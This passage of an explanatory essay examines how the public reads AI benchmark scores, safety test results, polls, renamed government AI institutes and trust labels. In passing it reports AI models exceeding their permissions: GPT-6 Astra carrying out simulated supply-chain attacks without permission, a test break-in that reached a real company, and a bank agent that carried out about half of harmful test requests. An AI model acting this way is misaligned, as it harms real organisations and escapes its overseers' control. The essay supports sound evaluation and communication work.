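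A leaderboard usually shows only a score and a rank. Readers have to know already that a high rank on a preference arena isn't evidence of how a model handles harmful requests or whether it leaks information.

People also judge AI by using it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four US adults uses chatbots every day. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a November 2025 poll of 1,090 US adults, 21% used AI daily in their personal lives, up from 14% in April 2025.

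Daily use is good evidence about the tasks a person does often, perhaps better than any benchmark, but it is poor evidence about rare failures. If a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer to one question in 1,000, a user who asks it five questions a day for a month has about a 14% chance of receiving one, and she may not recognise it. She also can't find out from her own conversations whether the model could break into a company's network, or whether a stranger could extract a letter she uploaded.

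### What the polls measured

The public's views of AI are much better documented than its understanding of AI tests. Two polls asked American adults about the pace of AI development. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults for one of them, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on this poll, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the wording of the answers. The other poll is in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

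| Answer | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Pew, 17–23 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Too fast" (Pew: "too quickly") | 64% | 63% |
| "About right" (Pew: "at about the right pace") | 27% | 19% |
| "Too slow" (Pew: "too slowly") | 8% | 2% |
| "Not sure" | No figure given | 16% |

The apparent rise in the share of people comfortable with the pace between February and September may come from a difference in how the polls counted answers. Pew's figures include people who weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so people with no firm view may have chosen "about right" when they had to pick. The share who think AI is moving too fast hardly differs between the polls, so that finding looks more reliable than the others.

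Support for slowing AI down doesn't show what people think of testing. Someone might want a slowdown because of her job, a data centre near her house or a story about a break-in. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but a person can hold that view without having heard of a safety evaluation.

Safety tests may also not cover what worries people most. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that the most common fear was losing jobs to AI (64%), followed by cognitive dependency, or relying on AI to think for them (56%). The main safety ratings in system cards concern weapons, hacking and misconduct by the model. People who hear that a model is "safe" may assume it was tested for the risks they worry about, even when it wasn't.

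In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the public's views of AI with those of staff at Anthropic, their employer or sponsor. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff, who answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

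A benchmark score describes a model's current abilities, so if the two groups already agree about those, publishing more scores may do little to bring their forecasts together. Personal experience could explain part of the gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults reported that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Staff may have better tools or jobs that suit AI better, and they have reasons to be hopeful about their employer's product. The survey can't separate these causes. Agreement about current abilities also isn't evidence that either group understands how those abilities are measured.

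How much people trust AI also doesn't show whether they understand its tests. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their trust in it stayed low. Someone who distrusts AI because they know how little a test covers would give the pollster the same answer as someone who distrusts it because they misread a headline.

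### How readers interpret a percentage

There is very little direct evidence on how ordinary readers interpret benchmark scores or phrases such as "passed safety tests". Research on weather forecasts suggests that readers are likely to misunderstand what the figures refer to. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Forecasters mean that it rains on about three in ten days with such conditions. Most people in New York chose that meaning. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

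Those people had heard such forecasts for years and could read the number, but they didn't know what it was a percentage of. AI scores leave this unclear too. If the bank tells customers that its agent has "93% accuracy", a customer might think that 93% of the facts in each reply are right, or that she has a 93% chance of getting her dispute settled. The bank only knows that the agent settled 93% of a particular set of requests. That people misread AI scores this way is a guess until somebody asks them.

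### Safety, security and measurement

Governments have also changed the names of the bodies that run or coordinate tests. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government wanted the name to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, criticised the exclusion of bias. A biased model that rejects a good job applicant does harm, but that kind of harm doesn't fit easily under "security".

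The new name doesn't describe all the institute's work either. Its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks without permission, for example, is about the model's propensities. A bank customer who hears that the "AI Security Institute" tested a model might also reasonably think somebody checked whether her data could leak.

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and wanted the centre to support American innovation while keeping systems secure. Critics feared that a body created to look for dangers would now promote the industry. The centre still tests models for dangerous abilities in cyber, chemical and biological work, though its name no longer mentions safety.

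The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members presented the new name as a better description of their technical work. The name is accurate, but "measurement" could refer to a model's speed as easily as its danger, so outsiders can no longer tell from the name why governments set up the network. Singapore and Japan still have AI Safety Institutes, and the "S" in "AISI" can stand for "Safety" or "Security".

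What each body tests and publishes matters more than its name. Names probably matter most to people who see nothing else, such as someone who reads only the headline "government institute clears model." It is unknown whether the name changes affected anyone's understanding.

### Two ways to misread a result

People may mistake high scores for proof of safety. Companies can encourage this through safetywashing, but it can also happen when no one intends to mislead. Version A of the bank's agent gave away no strangers' records, so the bank could truthfully advertise that the agent "passed every security test". A customer might then trust it to stop a fraudster, even though it carried out about half of the harmful requests.

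"Independently tested" can also suggest more testing than took place. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, and often share a connection with other testers that limits how many questions they can send. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Readers can't judge a finding of no problems without knowing how long the outside testers had.

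The opposite worry is that people will mistake an alarming test result for a real-world event. One headline about Astra's simulated attacks on software maintainers put the words "in Testing" at the end, where a phone might cut them off. In another headline, GPT-6.2 Astra "blew through" the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours. Five hours was its fastest run, and the test network had no human defenders. Someone who reads such stories every week could conclude that AI systems are constantly attacking real companies, or get tired of the warnings and stop reading them.

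The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test but reached a real company, so "it was only a test" isn't a safe reply to news of a dangerous result. A news story about such a result should say early on whether anything outside the test environment changed. It did in the Hugging Face break-in, but not in Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks.

Both mistakes are plausible, and a single reader could make both. There is no reliable measure of how common either is. The polls on the pace of AI don't show this, because people who worry about AI might still accept "passed safety tests" at face value when choosing a chatbot.

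### Explainers and labels

Journalists and commentators already explain some of what AI tests mean. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) introduced NPR's audience to outside evaluators. The headline overstates what any current test can do, but the summary below it raises questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through OpenAI's November system card for people who won't read it. The post puts short comments beside OpenAI's findings, so readers can tell the two apart. For example, OpenAI found that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so interprets similar scores as losing ground. Mowshowitz also skips whatever looks as expected, which saves time but means that readers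 who rely on the post will see more of the surprises than of the routine results.

The public also sees short labels, such as the letter grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives companies in its AI Safety Index. The grades are easy to compare, but they cover companies' practices, and a customer could mistake one for a rating of the chatbot she uses.

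In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues published a study of certification labels, which tell users that an auditor has found an AI system trustworthy. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. The labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But the interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about data more readily than doubts about how well a system works.

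This is useful evidence that labels affect people, but weaker evidence that labels inform them, because a good label should sometimes lower trust. If the bank put the same seal on Versions A and C and customers trusted both more, the seal would have worked as advertising and hidden the difference that matters to a fraud victim.

The bank could test a label before using it. It might show 300 people "passed safety tests" and another 300 a fuller version: "The agent carried out 31 of 60 test requests that would have harmed someone." Both groups would then answer the same questions, such as whether the agent would reliably stop a transfer to a fraudster and whether the test covered stolen records. With these group sizes, the margin of error on the difference in correct answers would be at most about eight percentage points. The bank should also test a label for a good agent, to check that the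 longer wording helps people tell a good agent from a bad one and doesn't just frighten them.
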